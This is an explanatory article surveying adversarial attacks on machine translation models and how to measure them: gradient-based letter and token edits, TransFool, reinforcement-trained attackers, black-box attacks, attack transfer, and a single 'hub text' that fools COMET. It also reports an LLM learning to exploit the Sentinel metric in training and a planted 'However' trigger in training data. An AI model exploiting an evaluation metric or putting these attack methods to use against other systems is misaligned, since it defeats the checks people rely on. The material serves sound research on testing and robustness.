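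Wu and colleagues also designed an attack for this setting. It removed the translation of the chosen word in 72.9% of cases while changing about 12% of the sentence. It succeeded in 57.9% of a much larger set of 53,834 cases from web text. These success rates are probably still too high. Human raters rated 34% of 100 altered news sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless, so most did not clearly meet the requirement that the sentence make sense. The check also counts a correct translation as an error if the dictionary doesn't list it.

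The new setting is also narrower than the criterion of Michel and colleagues. It rules out "Psy6hothearpeiut" because that attack misspells the targeted word, even though a German reader might work out the word. It also tests only whether an attacker can remove a word, so it gives little evidence about the more worrying case in which someone makes a threat appear in a harmless message. In the older test, even with the invalid cases subtracted, Seq2Sick inserted its word in about a third of the sentences, but that count doesn't reflect whether the altered sentences made sense.

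### Testing without reference translations

Wu and colleagues could use so many sentences because their test doesn't need a human translation of each one. Software engineers use a method called metamorphic testing when they don't know the right output for any single input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For a translation system, that could mean changing one word of the source and checking that the rest of the translation stays the same. The edit can change the meaning, as long as the tester can predict which part of the translation it should affect. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, a 2024 paper, credits Pesu and colleagues with first applying the method to translation.

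He and colleagues used this method to find the sentence about living on campus with tall people. Their technique, structure-invariant testing, assumes that sentences which differ by one word should have translations with the same grammatical structure. It masks a noun or adjective in an English sentence and has BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context, suggest replacements. It then sends all the versions to the translation service and runs a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations between words, on each translation. If n_r(t) is the number of relations of type r in a translation t, the distance between two translations is

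$$D(t, t') = \sum_r |n_r(t) - n_r(t')|$$

The tool reports a case if the distance is above a threshold that the tester chooses.

In the test on 200 news sentences, He and colleagues read every reported case and found a real error in 69.5% of those from Google Translate and 70% of those from Bing. When they compared the translations as plain strings of characters, only 55.0% and 58.8% of the reported cases contained a real error. In one case, Google Translate correctly translated a phrase about "bastions of privilege", but when the tool changed "bastions" to "prisoners", the Chinese translation meant "prisoners' privilege".

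Some of the errors occurred even without the edits. In the reported cases, Google Translate made 55 distinct errors on the original news sentences and another 79 that appeared only in the altered ones. So the method is better understood as a way to find mistakes than as a measure of how fragile a system is.

In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, the same three researchers did the opposite, keeping a phrase fixed and changing the text around it. Their tool, Purity, takes a noun phrase from a sentence, translates it alone and as part of a longer text, and counts the Chinese characters in the standalone translation that are missing from the longer one. Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood", but its Chinese for "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie.

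On the same 200 sentences, Purity found 123 incorrect translations by Google and 142 by Bing. Its precision, the share of reported pairs that contained a real error, was 79.3% for Google and 78.3% for Bing. Most of the false alarms came from phrases with more than one correct translation. Bing, for example, used two different Chinese words for "parts" in "other parts of the world", and both were right. When the tool ignored differences of up to two characters, 115 of its 122 reports were correct, but it missed many of the errors it had found before. Structure-invariant testing, rerun for comparison, had a precision between 62.7% and 70.5%.

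These numbers are for Google Translate and Bing in 2019 and 2020. He and colleagues noticed that some of the errors disappeared soon after they published them. The method can be used on newer systems because it needs only their output. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that tests LLMs with 36 of the 191 checks of this kind that its developers collected, and calls such testing "unexpectedly underexplored". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work that applies such testing to problems like hallucination and fairness, and work that uses LLMs to invent new checks. LLMs often choose their words partly at random, so a tester would first have to translate the unaltered sentence several times to see how much the output varies anyway.

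### Can the scores be fooled?

The scores that Michel and colleagues compared all count matching words or characters. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), researchers have since moved to trained metrics, which agree much better with human judgment, and COMET is the most widely used of them. But a trained metric is also a neural network, so it may have adversarial examples too.

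Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found an extreme one. They looked for a single text that COMET would rate highly as the translation of any sentence. COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, so they first searched for the list that would get the highest average score in the translation's place. A second model then turned that list back into text. Finally, they went through the text one position at a time, trying all 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary and keeping whichever raised the score most.

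The result is a meaningless jumble of Japanese, Chinese, Czech, Burmese and Thai. Deguchi and colleagues used it as the translation of every sentence in an English-to-Japanese test set that they had kept out of the search, and it scored 79.1 on COMET. M2M100, a fairly small translation model, scored 71.4 by translating the sentences. In German, a different jumble scored 67.8 and M2M100 scored 66.0.

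A translation system is very unlikely to produce such a text by accident, and chrF easily detects it, giving the Japanese jumble 2.7 and M2M100's translation 21.4. The danger is greater when a program searches for high or low scores. Zogaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained LLMs to write sentences that are hard to translate. One model learned to exploit Sentinel, a metric that estimates difficulty. It got the lowest Sentinel score, but translations of its sentences scored slightly higher on COMET than translations of the original sentences, so the text was no harder for the translation models. Training on the average COMET score of two translation models worked better, and lowered the other scores as well.

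Trained metrics also misjudge output that a broken system could easily produce. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that XCOMET gave 73.8% to empty translations and 82.0% to outputs that copied the source. If an attack made a system return nothing, a researcher relying on XCOMET would see only moderate damage. Huang (2023) found the opposite error in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*. When words and letters in translations were altered, COMET and two other trained metrics tended to penalise the altered translations more than human raters did, which would make a mostly harmless attack look serious.

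The reference translation is another weak point, because the damage formula treats it as correct. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert annotations of the human references in nine WMT test sets from 2022 to 2024 and found errors in 19% to 87% of segments, depending on the set. The human reference was not the best translation in any of the three 2024 language pairs.

Kim and colleagues then deliberately put errors into good references to test whether metrics would detect them. In 38% of segments, xCOMET-XXL scored the same translation higher against a reference with one wrong name than against the correct reference. MetricX-24-XXL, another trained metric, did so in 30%. Across all the kinds of error in the study, native speakers preferred the correct reference to the altered one 99.8% of the time. The exact percentages need confirming, though, because wrong names in the same experiment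 raised chrF by 43 points on average. Changing a few names should have a far smaller effect, so the altered references may have differed in some other way.

Deguchi and colleagues recommend using several metrics together with human evaluation. The value of human evaluation depends on which cases people read. For example, He and colleagues read only the cases their tool had reported, so they could count its false alarms but not the errors it missed. Similarly, researchers who read only the attacks that chrF rates as successful will miss the sentence that lost its month. Michel and colleagues avoided this problem in their rating study by choosing sentence pairs at random, whatever their scores.

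## How are the most damaging changes found?

White-box attackers use gradients to choose which edits to test, while black-box attackers have to work from the translations the system returns. Researchers built the attacks below against encoder-decoder models, so the success rates don't apply to LLMs.

### The effect of one letter

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a charCNN model like the one Belinkov and Bisk trained. Such a model receives each letter as a list of numbers, with one place for every character in the alphabet. The letter's own place contains a 1 and all the others contain 0. Replacing "a" with "b" therefore subtracts 1 from the place for "a" and adds 1 to the place for "b".

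Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the log-loss J for those two places. For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly each gradient times the change in its place:

$$\Delta J \approx g_b \cdot (+1) + g_a \cdot (-1) = g_b - g_a$$

Here is an example with made-up numbers. The source contains the German word "Haus" (house). At the second letter, the gradient is 0.2 for "a", 1.1 for "e" and 0.5 for "i". Changing "a" to "e" should raise the loss by 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and changing it to "i" should raise it by 0.3. At the third letter, the gradient is −0.4 for "u" and 0.3 for "k", so changing "u" to "k" should raise the loss by 0.7. The attacker would choose "Heus". The change to "k" should raise the loss more than the change to "i", even though "k" has the smaller gradient, because removing the "u" also raises the loss.

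The attacker only needs to run the network forward once, to compute the loss, and backward once, to compute the gradients. These two runs give an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Insertions, deletions and swaps work the same way, except that each counts as several replacements at once. For instance, deleting a letter moves all the later letters of the word one place forward.

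The estimate assumes a small step, but nothing lies halfway between "Haus" and "Heus", and the loss may not change at a steady rate from one to the other. To see how much this matters, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one letter in every word of their German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the real one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the estimates put the sentences in exactly the right order. The real increases also varied more than the estimated ones. So the estimate is good enough to shortlist edits, but it doesn't reliably predict how much damage an edit will do.

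### From one edit to several

Ebrahimi and colleagues used three ways of combining edits. The quickest, one-shot search, uses a single set of gradients to make the best edit in every word at once. It doesn't account for how one edit can change the effect of another.

Greedy search makes the single best edit in the whole text, recomputes the gradients and repeats. It takes later effects into account, but it can't undo a bad early choice. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partly edited versions of the sentence, five in this case. It ranks them by the real loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. With a limit of r edits, it needs on the order of 5r forward and backward runs.

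The attacker chooses a loss to match the goal. An untargeted attack raises J(x, y), the loss on the whole correct translation. To remove a word t, the attacker raises only J(x, t), the loss on that word. To insert a word t′ in its place, the attacker lowers J(x, t′), which makes t′ more probable. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that removing a single word can be damaging, since the word could be "not" or "joked". They also suggest a benign use, making private information harder to translate.

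For untargeted attacks, using gradients to choose the changes helped surprisingly little. On French text, letter replacements chosen by gradient lowered the model's score to 4.27 BLEU, and random ones lowered it to 6.98. With insertions, the scores were 4.74 and 4.85. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen by gradient. These attacks changed nearly every word, and the model was so brittle that errors on this scale ruined its output however they were chosen. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that attacks on such a system should have a more specific goal if researchers want to compare them.

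Using gradients greatly reduced the number of character changes needed to remove a particular word from the translation. With French sources, greedy search, which uses gradients, needed 1.9 changes on average, while random editing needed 7.7. Greedy search also queried the model about 2,300 times per attack, compared with 8,900 for random editing. However, the two methods took about equally long because computing gradients takes time. The averages for character changes cover only attacks that removed the word, including some that also badly damaged the rest of the translation.

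Inserting a word was much harder. The easiest version was to replace a word with the one the model ranked second most likely. Attacks that aimed for the hundredth most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often, and their edits were more drastic. Changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" was enough to replace "feminist" with "ruin". To replace "competition" with "throwaway", the attack turned "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader could decipher, so it isn't strictly an adversarial example.

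### Replacing whole words

Anyone can see a misspelling, and a spell-checker may remove it. This is one reason why later attacks mostly replace whole words or subword tokens. The gradient estimate still works if the attacker applies it to the tokens' embeddings. If a token has the embedding e(a) and the loss has the gradient g at that position, replacing it with b changes the loss by about

$$\Delta J \approx g \cdot \big(e(b) - e(a)\big)$$

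It is hard to change a sentence without altering its meaning. The similar-word attack of Michel and colleagues, which later papers call kNN, replaces a token only with one of its nearest neighbours in the translation model's embedding space. But that space reflects what is useful for translating, so two tokens can be close together without meaning the same thing.

Seq2Sick, a targeted attack from 2020, searches the same space by treating the sentence's tokens as points that can move freely. It moves the points in whatever direction serves the attack, then moves each one to the nearest real token, a step called projection. According to *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023), it also penalizes the distance each token moves, which tends to leave most tokens unchanged.

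Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, kept the idea of moving and projecting but brought in a separate language model to judge meaning and fluency. Their attack looks for the sentence that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + 20\,L_{\text{sim}} + 1.8\,L_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the correct translation's tokens, so lowering it makes the correct translation less likely. The second is the average distance between the old and new tokens in the language model's embedding space. The third is the language model's own loss on the new sentence, which is high if the sentence is unnatural. The weights 20 and 1.8 came from trial runs.

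In each round, TransFool first moves all the tokens a small step in the direction that lowers L. It then replaces each one with the nearest real token in the language model's representation. Most tokens return to the original word, and a few become something else. If the resulting sentence is new, TransFool has the translation model translate it and computes the BLEU score against the human translation of the original. It stops when the score falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 rounds.

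In one example, the original sentence begins "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec", and the French translation then said that Quebec, which is part of the country's biggest experiment, has 5,000 drivers. The new name should change only one word of the correct translation, but the model's translation also dropped "most eager" and "enlisting", which is a real error. On the same sentence, Seq2Sick produced "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments", which has no correct translation.

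The relaxed attack, by Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, avoids projection by keeping a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the sentence. The original token starts as the most likely, and the attack then adjusts the probabilities by gradient. Choosing a single token is a discrete step with no gradient, so during this stage the model receives a mixture of embeddings in which one token usually dominates, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. After 100 rounds, the attack draws 100 actual sentences from the probabilities and keeps the one with the worst translation. In one case it changed "working group" to "working Players", and the German translation left the whole name of the group in English.

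### Which word-level attack is strongest?

Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared TransFool with kNN and with a version of Seq2Sick they had adapted to untargeted attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the translation's BLEU score by more than half. The table gives the results for English-to-French translation by Marian, an openly available model. The similarity scores cover only the successful attacks. They come from a neural network that compares the meanings of sentences, and a score of 1 means the meanings are identical.

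| Attack | Success rate | Similarity of source | Tokens changed | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 0.83 | 15.3% | 26.5 s |
| kNN | 36.5% | 0.76 | 24.5% | 1.5 s |
| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 0.56 | 25.3% | 38.9 s |

The share of tokens changed also covers only successful attacks. Seq2Sick succeeded least often, and when it did, it had usually changed the meaning a lot. The language model explains much of TransFool's advantage in keeping the meaning. Without the language model's embeddings, TransFool's success rate hardly changed, but the average similarity over all sentences fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

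The relaxed attack succeeded on 71.8% of sentences against the same kind of model, with the same definition of success. But Sadrizadeh and colleagues used different test sentences, so the two-point difference from TransFool means little. The clearer advantage is speed, at under 8 seconds per sentence. The success rates in Wu and colleagues' study of targeted attacks are not comparable with these, because an attack there had to add or remove a particular word to succeed.

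### Training a program to attack

Both of these attacks start from scratch on every sentence and need a human translation of it. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to make the edits. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded.

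The attacking network goes through a sentence from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with one of up to 12 similar tokens. A second network, the discriminator, checks whether the altered source still matches the correct translation. The attacker gets a small reward for every step that passes this check and a large one at the end for the relative drop in the translation's BLEU score. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in a batch, the round ends with a penalty. The two networks take turns training, so the attacker has to find edits that pass the check even as the discriminator improves.

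Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card. After that, the attack needed neither gradients nor human translations. Zou and colleagues compared it with a gradient search based on Michel and colleagues' work and with random noise, and had people rate from 0 to 5 how well the altered sources kept their meaning. These are the results for a Chinese-to-English model that uses subword tokens:

| Attack | BLEU | Meaning kept |
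|---|---|---|
| None | 44.06 | – |
| Random noise, lighter setting | 34.44 | 1.45 |
| Gradient search, 20% of tokens | 35.52 | 3.88 |
| Gradient search, 40% of tokens | 28.18 | 2.90 |
| Trained attacker | 35.48 | 3.79 |

The trained attacker did no better than a gradient search that changed 20% of the tokens, but it is faster and can attack text that nobody has translated. Random noise damaged the score as much as either method, but mostly by making the Chinese unreadable.

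The trained attacker also tended to change the names of people, places and organisations, numbers, and suffixes, without instructions about which kinds of words to change. Developers already knew that names and numbers are hard to translate, but had paid less attention to suffixes. In one Chinese sentence, the Yemeni authorities were holding the people involved in a crime. When the attacker replaced the suffix for "person" with a similar one, in the translation the authorities were holding the victim instead. Another sentence was about electing the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic. The attacker wrote the ordinals with digits and replaced one classifier for people with another, and the translation was about electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic".

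Zou and colleagues also reversed the reward to see whether small edits could make translations better. The edits didn't improve translation overall, but they helped with quite a few sentences. In one case the model had left out the name of the Chinese minister Qian Qichen, and changing the final full stop to a dash restored it. This suggests that the original translation was partly a matter of luck, and that a search over small edits will find some that improve a translation as well as some that damage it.

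### Attacks that need only the output

A BLEU score can fall by half without much change in what the reader understands. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, therefore designed an attack, ACT, to change the category of the translation, for example from a negative film review to a positive one. Without using the translation model's internals, ACT submits sentences to it and passes the translations to a classifier that scores each possible category.

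ACT first works out which words matter. It leaves out one word at a time and measures how much this lowers the score

$$S = w_z + 3\,\text{sim}(y, y')$$

Here w_z is the classifier's raw score for the original category z, and sim(y, y′) is the BLEU similarity between the original translation y and the new one y′. A word matters if removing it makes the original category less likely or changes the translation a lot. ACT then replaces words with similar ones that pass checks on grammar and meaning. The replacements come either from an embedding space, as in the older attack TextFooler, or from BERT's predictions for a masked word.

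The attack stops only when the similarity between the two translations is below 0.4 and the classifier scores some other category more than 2 higher than the original one. Without the similarity condition, ACT might fool the classifier but leave the translation correct. For example, Marian correctly translated the altered review "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting" into French, but the classifier wrongly labeled the translation positive. In a successful attack, ACT changed "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film", and the French translation described the film as completely disgusting.

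The version of ACT based on TextFooler changed the category of 40.2% of film reviews translated by Marian into French, according to a second classifier not used in the attack. The figures were 10.2% for TransFool, 9.0% for kNN and 2.1% for Seq2Sick. The comparison favours ACT because it was the only one of the four designed to change the category. With news articles, ACT changed the topic in only 22.8% of cases.

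The 40.2% is probably too high. Sadrizadeh and colleagues had fluent French speakers read 80 of the successful translations and report 71.3% agreement, but the paper is unclear about what the readers agreed with. It first describes the figure as agreement with the dataset's labels, which would mean that most of these reviews had kept their original sentiment. It then describes it as agreement with the classifier, which would mean that most had changed. Even on the second interpretation, only about 29% of the reviews (71.3% of the 40.2%) would really have changed category.

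### Are translation models fragile?

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, found that translation models are "only slightly vulnerable". The choice of models doesn't explain why their finding differs from TransFool's, because both teams attacked Marian and mBART50, a multilingual model. Language doesn't explain it either. Burnyshev and colleagues attacked a Marian model that translates from English into Russian, and TransFool had a success rate of 75.8% on that language pair.

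The gradient attack of Burnyshev and colleagues has stricter editing rules than TransFool. It can replace each token only once, and only with a token above a set level of similarity. It can't change punctuation, common function words, or the first and last tokens. It also can't replace a token that begins a word with one that continues a word. TransFool has none of these prohibitions, but it penalizes moving away from the original sentence.

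The larger difference between the studies is how they define damage. Burnyshev and colleagues ran each attack at several strengths and compared how much the source changed with how much the translation changed. In most cases the two amounts were about equal, so by this measure the model had correctly translated a distorted sentence. TransFool's success rate counts only the fall in BLEU, regardless of how much the source changed.

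BLEU falls quickly even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model's translation of a 20-word sentence matches the reference exactly. An attack then changes three words that are well apart, and the model translates the new sentence perfectly, so three words of its output differ from the old reference. Of the output's 17 four-word sequences, 12 now contain a changed word. The BLEU score drops from 100 to about 54, nearly enough to count as a successful attack under TransFool's rule. TransFool changed about 14% of tokens on average, close to the 15% of words changed in this example.

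The measured damage depends on the metric. In English-to-French translation, TransFool lowered Marian's BLEU score by 57% but its chrF score by only 23%. Burnyshev and colleagues also found different results with different metrics. At the best setting of their character-level attack, the translations lost 0.25 more similarity than the sources did on a chrF scale of 0 to 1. The difference was −0.01 on BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network. For their gradient attack, the difference was 0.13 on chrF and −0.01 on BERTScore.

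TransFool still did real damage. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured both sides with BLEURT-20, another trained metric, the altered source kept a similarity of 0.64 to the original and the translation lost 56% of its quality. These sum to 1.20, above the threshold of 1 in Michel and colleagues' criterion. They also translated the French output back into English with a second model. The result had a similarity to the source of 0.81 for unaltered sentences and 0.73 for attacked ones. So the translations did get worse, but by much less than a success rate of 69% suggests. In a small survey, bilingual readers shown altered English sentences rated the human translation of the *original* sentence as a better match than the model's output.

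"Stand strong" is also an overstatement. Even if the source and the translation change equally on average, some translations will still change far more than their sources, and an attacker can pick those. The strongest attack in the study, shuffling letters, was also the simplest. It turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", and the Russian output was mostly the same scrambled letters. That is a large change to the source, though a patient reader can still work out the sentence.

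### Do attacks work on other models?

An attacker who can't see inside a system might build an attack on a public model and hope that it also works on the real target. The early evidence for this transfer looks strong. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack, TransFool, used gradients from Marian to attack mBART50's English-to-French translation and succeeded on 70.2% of sentences. It succeeded on only 60.7% when it used mBART50's own gradients. WSLS, a competing black-box attack that replaces words by trial and error, succeeded on 56.2% and needed about 1,400 queries per sentence, compared with 27 for TransFool.

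Sentences that TransFool built using an English-to-German model even succeeded against an English-to-French model, 60.5% of the time. Neither test measures transfer alone, because TransFool still checked how the target model translated each candidate and kept searching until a translation was bad enough.

Seq2Sick and kNN did not use these checks. They succeeded about as often on mBART50 with sentences built for Marian (26.0% for Seq2Sick and 33.7% for kNN) as with sentences built for mBART50 itself (25.5% and 30.8%). The two models may share weaknesses, but the same result would appear if the altered sentences were garbled or had a different meaning, because any model's output would then move away from the old reference.

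Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained one attacker against a Transformer and another against an older type of network, then tested each on both models. In English-to-German translation, the first attacker lowered the two models' scores by 9.8 and 8.2 points, and the second lowered them by 4.9 and 4.1. The damage depended much more on which attacker was used than on whether it had trained against the model it attacked. The first attacker also changed more of the source text.

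In *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (2022), Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues ran a stricter test on eight models that translate from English into German, Czech or Chinese. They edited 1,418 news sentences using a database of 2.3 million paraphrases to preserve their meaning. For each sentence, a program generated up to 1,000 variants and chose one that changed the source little and the translation a lot. An attack on a model counted as successful only if the translations degraded more than the sources did over the whole test set.

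Merkhofer and colleagues also corrected a flaw in that comparison: the same difference in meaning can produce very different chrF scores in different languages. For one pair of sentences about an election in Afghanistan, the chrF similarity was 0.61 in English and 0.13 in Chinese. A change that looks small in English can therefore look much larger in Chinese. To correct for this, they scored many random pairs of text fragments in every language and used the results to convert each score to its English equivalent.

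Finally, they tested attackers who have no human translations. The program instead measured how far an edit moved the translation from the model's original output. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model used to build the attack | Tests | With human translations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One other model | 56 | 16 | 2 |
| All seven other models | 8 | 7 | 4 |

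All the attacks worked on the model they were built for, but they seldom transferred to other models. Only 2 of 56 transferred when the attacker had no human translations, and 16 did when it had them. Without the correction for language, those counts would have been 9 and 31. Merkhofer and colleagues suggest that an attacker who lacks a correct translation ends up changing parts of the output that were already wrong, and those errors are specific to one model.

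These counts are for whole test sets, but many attacks on single sentences succeeded. Even without human translations, 35% of the transferred edits damaged the translation more than the source. The attacks failed overall because most of the other edits changed the source more than the translation. The overall failure matters little to someone who only wants to ruin one message, though they can't tell beforehand which edits will work.

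The last row of the table shows a partial way around this. When the program chose edits that worked on average against seven models, half of the attacks succeeded against an eighth model it had never queried. The success rate rose as Merkhofer and colleagues added more models. An attacker can also train a copy of the target model on the target's translations and attack the copy.

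## What do attacks show about the cues a model relies on?

In 2020, Google Translate mistranslated "spring" in the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as the German "Quelle", a spring of water. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) reports that removing only the word "hot" led the system to translate the sentence correctly, so "hot" must have caused the error.

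A perturbation can explain a translation because the researcher changes one thing, holds the rest of the sentence constant and attributes any difference in the output to the change. This reasoning is sound for one sentence and one system, but it does not show why "hot" had this effect or how many other sentences have the same problem.

### Mapping the influence of every word

Removing one word tests only that word. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) presents a method that estimates how much each source word affects each word of the translation, using only the system's output.

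The method first makes variants of the sentence with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the sentence into a list of numbers, adds random noise and turns the result back into text. The network turned "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "Students said they looked forward to his history" and "Some students said they really went to his class". In the translation experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made 100 variants of each sentence and had the system translate them all.

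The second step is a logistic regression for each word of the original translation. It estimates the probability that the word yⱼ still appears when the system translates a variant:

$$P(y_j \text{ appears}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \theta_{ij}\, s_i\Big)$$

Here sᵢ is 1 if the variant still contains the i-th source word and 0 if it doesn't, and σ turns any number into a probability. A large weight θᵢⱼ means the target word tends to disappear when the source word does.

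A ten-word sentence with a ten-word translation has 100 of these weights, too many to read easily. The last step therefore sorts the words into groups so that the links between groups have as little total weight as possible, while allowing for the uncertainty in each weight. For the sentence about the students, the method found two groups that mostly matched the sentence's two phrases, whether the translator was Microsoft's Azure service, another neural model or a person.

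Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether the method could find a real cause by planting one in the training data. They took about 6,000 pairs of English and French sentences in which the French used the informal "tu", and put "However" in front of the English. They trained a model on these pairs and a million others without "however". The model translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu". The method linked "However" strongly to "tu" and its verb, and when the researchers removed "However", the model switched to the formal register.

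They also applied the method to Azure's translations of English sentences that don't specify anyone's gender. It linked "charming" to "danseuse", the French word for a female dancer, which is suspicious because a man can be a charming dancer too. It also linked "doctor" to "ce" (this), but that is weaker evidence of bias, since "ce" has to agree with the masculine noun "médecin".

The method's variants change several words at once, and some are nonsense, such as "What having they: visit to his language?" The regression adds up the effects of separate words, so it can't represent a case where "hot" matters only because "spring" comes next. It also records only which of the original words remain, so if a new word changes the translation, the regression attributes the change to the loss of the old one. A strong link is therefore best treated as a hypothesis and tested with a single edit, as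 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did with "However".

### Words that pull towards the wrong sense

Emelin and colleagues suspected that the "hot spring" error was part of a pattern. A model may learn which words tend to occur near each sense of an ambiguous word, then use those associations to choose a sense even when the rest of the sentence rules it out.

To test this, they collected English nouns, such as "spring" and "boot", whose unrelated meanings have different German translations. They trained three kinds of network on film subtitles and again on news, for a total of six models. They also counted how often each context word occurred with each sense in the training data. In the subtitles, "summer" and "winter" were among the words that occurred most often with "spring" when it meant the season, and "hot" and "water" were among the most frequent when it meant a water source.

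Let n(w, c) be the number of times that the word w occurred with the sense c. The pull of a sentence S towards c is the average over the words in the sentence:

$$B(S, c) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w \in S} n(w, c)$$

To predict errors, Emelin and colleagues took the pull towards the strongest wrong sense and subtracted the pull towards the correct one:

$$D = B(S, c_{\text{wrong}}) - B(S, c_{\text{right}})$$

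Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "hot" occurred 300 times with the water source and 40 times with the season, "wife" occurred 5 and 25 times, and the other words never occurred with either. The sentence about John has ten words, so its pull is 30.5 towards the water source and 6.5 towards the season. D is 24, which predicts an error.

Emelin and colleagues then computed D for sentences that the models had not seen in training. Its rank correlation with errors was between 0.69 and 0.73. Leaving ties aside, a random mistranslated sentence therefore has a higher D than a random correctly translated one 84% to 87% of the time. The models chose the wrong sense up to 6.1 times as often on the 3,000 sentences with the highest D as on 3,000 random ones. The best kind of model, the Transformer, got up to 96% of the random sentences right, but only 77% to 82% of the ones with the highest D.

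However, D also tends to be high when the correct sense is rare, because a common sense has more chances to occur with any word. Models are known to do badly on rare senses whatever the context. When Emelin and colleagues selected sentences only for the rarity of their correct sense, 73% of the subtitle sentences and 64% of the news sentences were ones they had also selected using D. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because a version of D that adjusts for how common the words and senses are also correlated with errors, at 0.63 to 0.71.

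An attack is a better test because it changes neither the ambiguous word nor its correct sense. Emelin and colleagues' program added one adjective to a sentence or replaced an existing one. To keep the result sensible, it used only adjectives that had described the same noun in the training data. If the noun was ambiguous, the adjective had to have described it in the correct sense. The researchers also used a language model to remove sentences that sounded much less natural than the original. An attack succeeded if the translation model had translated the ambiguous word correctly before the change and then gave it the wrong sense associated with the adjective.

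In one sentence, a driver "opens the boot" and takes out some flowers. The model correctly translated "boot" as "Kofferraum", the luggage space of a car. When the program changed the phrase to "opens the large boot", the model wrote "Stiefel", a boot that people wear.

The success rates ranged from 4.62% to 24.39%. Choosing adjectives by their association with the wrong sense worked up to 4.25 times as often as choosing them at random, and adjectives next to the ambiguous word worked best. This definition of success is far stricter than a fall in BLEU, the measure behind the higher rates of attacks like TransFool.

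The adjectives don't seem to have confused people. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense for 11.2% of the altered sentences and 11.5% of ordinary ones. But 11% is large compared with the attacks' success rates, and doubtful sentences may be more common among the successful attacks than in the whole set. The judges also rated the altered sentences as slightly less natural, at 3.94 out of 5 compared with 4.18. Emelin and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reference translations, which occasionally led the program to insert an adjective that fits the wrong sense, such as "vampire" before "bat" in a sentence about baseball.

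The same attacks rarely worked on different models, even when the models were trained on the same data. Emelin and colleagues trained a second Transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting values. Of the attacks that worked on at least one of the two, only 25.2% in subtitles and 12.4% in news worked on both. So an association in the training data makes an error more likely, but it doesn't determine which sentences a model will get wrong.

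### Pronouns and stereotypes

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the doctor is a woman. The English word "doctor" doesn't show this, but a Spanish translation has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) built a test called WinoMT from 3,888 such sentences. Half of the gendered roles match occupational stereotypes and half go against them. A program finds the job title in the translation and identifies its gender, agreeing with native speakers 87% of the time.

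Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on up to eight target languages, and two academic models on one language each. Google Translate gave the right gender in 63.6% of French sentences but only 37.7% of Russian sentences. All six systems did better when the job fitted the gender stereotype.

They then added "pretty" before every woman's job title and "handsome" before every man's. This raised Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. For instance, the system had translated "the baker" as "el panadero" (a man), though it went on to call the baker "ella" (she). It translated "the pretty baker" as "la panadera".

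This edit improves the translation, so it isn't an attack, but it shows which cues a system relies on in the same way. The pronoun already indicated the gender, so a system that used pronouns reliably would have gained little from the adjective. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the stereotype, because Stanovsky and colleagues report no test with a neutral adjective such as "tired". They also give results only for these three languages.

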